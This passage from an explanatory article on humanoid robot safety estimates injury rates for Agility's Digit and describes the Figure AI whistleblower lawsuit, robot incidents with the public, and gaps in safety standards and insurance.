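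The barriers are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use these hours as evidence about Digit 5. A robot cannot hit someone who is never within reach. Suppose that people were inside the barriers, with the robot running, for 0.1% of the time. The record would then contain only 65 hours near people, and the bound for those hours would be

3 ÷ 65 ≈ 0.046 serious injuries per hour near people,

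or one every 22 hours. Digit is surely much safer than that, but the evidence would have to come from somewhere other than its injury record. The earlier robot also differs from Digit 5 in its legs, its sensors and how much it can carry.

The hours behind barriers could still reveal how often Digit falls, because it can fall just as well with nobody there. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it falls once in 1,000 hours. If somebody is within reach 2% of the time and fails to get clear half the time, the rate at which it falls on people is

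0.001 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10⁻⁵ per hour.

The 65,000 hours would include about 65 such falls, enough to estimate the first factor fairly well. A published count of falls, with the cause of each, would be more useful for judging the risk of removing the barriers than the total number of hours. But it could understate that risk, because a robot that works around people may fall more often as it swerves and stops to avoid them.

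Ordinary task failures are much more common. Digit moved more than 100,000 bins in one of logistics company GXO's warehouses, with an accuracy of about 98%, according to TMTPost. If that means one bin in 50 went wrong, it failed about 2,000 times. A misplaced bin rarely hurts anyone, but a 98% success rate is a reason not to rely on the same software to keep people safe.

Evidence could accumulate much faster with Digit 5. Agility's orders, worth more than $300 million, come from a single customer with ties to the company. That customer has contracted for 1,000 robots over three years, provided they meet agreed specifications. If each robot works the 20 hours a day that Agility advertises, the fleet will run for 7.3 million hours a year. It would pass 65,000 hours in a little over three days. In five months it would pass 3 million hours, enough to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour if there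 were no failures. But if the true rate were as high as today's bound allows, the fleet would seriously injure about 340 people in the first year, and even that bound assumes that working beside people is no more dangerous than working behind a barrier.

Starting with a few robots therefore makes sense. According to Ticong, Agility expects a broader release only after it has gathered operational and safety data from the early units. The company could learn most from events more frequent than injuries, such as falls, failures to detect people and stops that came too late. Workers at the first sites would still bear the risk while it learned. GXO plans to start at two more warehouses in early 2027 with the older Digit 4 before switching to Digit 5, so the robots will probably also work some of their next hours behind barriers.

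### The lawsuit against Figure

Few outsiders can see what a humanoid maker knows about the harm its robots could do, but a lawsuit has made one set of claims public, though no court has tested them. Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian company developing humanoids for general use, including in homes. In a complaint filed on 21 November 2025, he alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that the company dismissed several of his concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

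Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired after warning*). The allegation rests on impact tests of a model called Figure 02, which Kalil also describes in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*. According to the complaint, the forces were about twenty times the pain threshold and more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door.

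A Figure spokesperson called the allegations "falsehoods", said the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and promised to fight the claims in court, according to a report carried by MEXC. Gruendel has asked for damages and a jury trial. A year after he filed the complaint, no ruling, settlement or trial date appears to have been reported.

If the alleged forces are right, Figure 02 would exceed the contact limits, and its safety would depend on detecting people, controlling its speed and stopping in time. But force measurements show only how severe a blow could be, not how often the robot would hit someone. Many factory arms can break a skull, and fences keep the risk acceptable. The allegation is more troubling for a robot meant for homes, where a child may be within reach and there will be no fence.

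The case is about why Figure dismissed Gruendel, and California protects workers who report practices they reasonably believe to be unsafe. A jury could therefore decide for either side without deciding whether the robots were too dangerous. A trial could still make the test results and the safety plan public. Gruendel's lawyers say he feared that Figure might mislead investors because it had shown them a plan that was later "gutted".

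### Robots among the public

People have already met humanoids outside factories, usually at shows and demonstrations. In one such encounter, mentioned earlier, a humanoid kicked a small child in China. Engineers reportedly said the robot functioned "as intended", but that leaves it unclear whether a person triggered the kick by remote control, the robot was playing back a fixed routine, or a learned policy moved its leg to keep it balanced.

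How to prevent the next injury depends on what caused this one. If an operator made the robot kick at the wrong moment, the operator needs training and a better view. If the robot was running a fixed routine, the space around it needs to be kept empty. If a balancing policy threw out the leg, the space needs to be kept empty and the policy needs more work, because nobody can predict when the leg will move. An empty space would have protected the child in all three cases, so the organisers could have prevented the injury without understanding the software.

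Agility Robotics says videos of humanoids bumping into or striking people, including children, show that the companies involved "have not prioritized their safety architectures". Agility competes with those companies and promotes safety as its advantage, so it is not a neutral judge. An organiser who lets a crowd too close may also be more to blame than the manufacturer. But the criticism seems fair when a company demonstrates a robot among children with only the robot's software or an operator to stop it.

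We can't calculate an injury rate from these incidents because nobody publishes how many hours humanoids spend near the public, and a filmed kick is far more likely to become known than an unfilmed one. Robots in demonstrations also do unusual things, such as dancing and fighting. A humanoid that carries laundry would kick less, but it would spend thousands of hours a year near the same few people.

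### Rules that are still being written

When Agility Robotics began selling Digit, no safety standard covered two-legged robots that have to balance, as Stacker notes. Agility is now leading work on one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that rely on active control to stay upright, but ISO had not published it by September 2026. The company is also contributing to an American technical report on the same kind of robot, TR R15.108. Agility has more experience of falling humanoids than most regulators, but it also has an interest in rules that its robots can meet. It argues that an industry-wide standard is better than each company's private practice, and the committee's other members do offer some protection against a rule written for one product.

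ISO 25785-1 will apply only to industrial robots, which leaves out many of the humanoids already being sold. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree sold 5,215 humanoids in 2025. TMTPost reports that in the first three quarters of that year, 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue came from research and education and only about 9% from industrial use. Stacker predicts that the standards for Digit in a warehouse will eventually govern a robot that folds laundry at home, but that would require a different standard or a much wider scope for this one.

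ISO 13482, published in 2014, is the main international standard for robots outside industry. It covers personal care robots, such as those that fetch things or help people walk. It sets performance levels for safety functions, but not a tolerable number of injuries. It also states that no complete, internationally recognised data existed on how hard a robot may hit someone before causing pain or injury. A revision extends the standard to service robots more generally, but critics object that it still sets no limits. The objection is strong for homes because, without a figure for children, each maker has to choose its own. Two makers could then both claim to follow the standard while allowing blows of very different force to a toddler's head. But a limit copied from healthy adult workers might be worse than none if makers took it as proof that their robots were safe around toddlers.

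In early 2026, China published a framework for standards on humanoid robots and embodied AI. Safety and ethics make up one of its six parts, and the others cover subjects such as components, computing and applications. The framework is a plan for which standards to write, so manufacturers cannot test a robot against it as they could against a force limit.

None of these documents states a tolerable rate of injury, and neither does American workplace law. Its general duty clause, which Agility Robotics says Digit is designed to satisfy, requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, but it doesn't define "likely" as a number. The EU Machinery Regulation also doesn't give the bodies that assess learned safety components an injury rate to check.

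Insurers may end up using a numerical limit on the rate of injury. Agility is developing a certification scheme for them alongside ISO 25785-1, and Hurst told Stacker that insurers need a way to understand the risk they are underwriting. Agility expects a rented Digit to bring in about $100,000 a year for five years, working about 7,300 hours a year. Suppose a serious injury costs the insurer $1 million. At 10⁻⁵ injuries per hour, the expected cost is $73,000 a year for each robot, which would ruin the business. At 10⁻⁶, it is $7,300, which the business could probably bear.

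That gives the company a strong reason to reach 10⁻⁶ and a much weaker one to go further. At 10⁻⁶, a fleet of 1,000 robots would still seriously injure about seven people a year. The calculation also depends on what an injury costs. The same robot could be insurable in a country where courts award small sums but not in one where they award large sums, even though the injuries would be equally severe.
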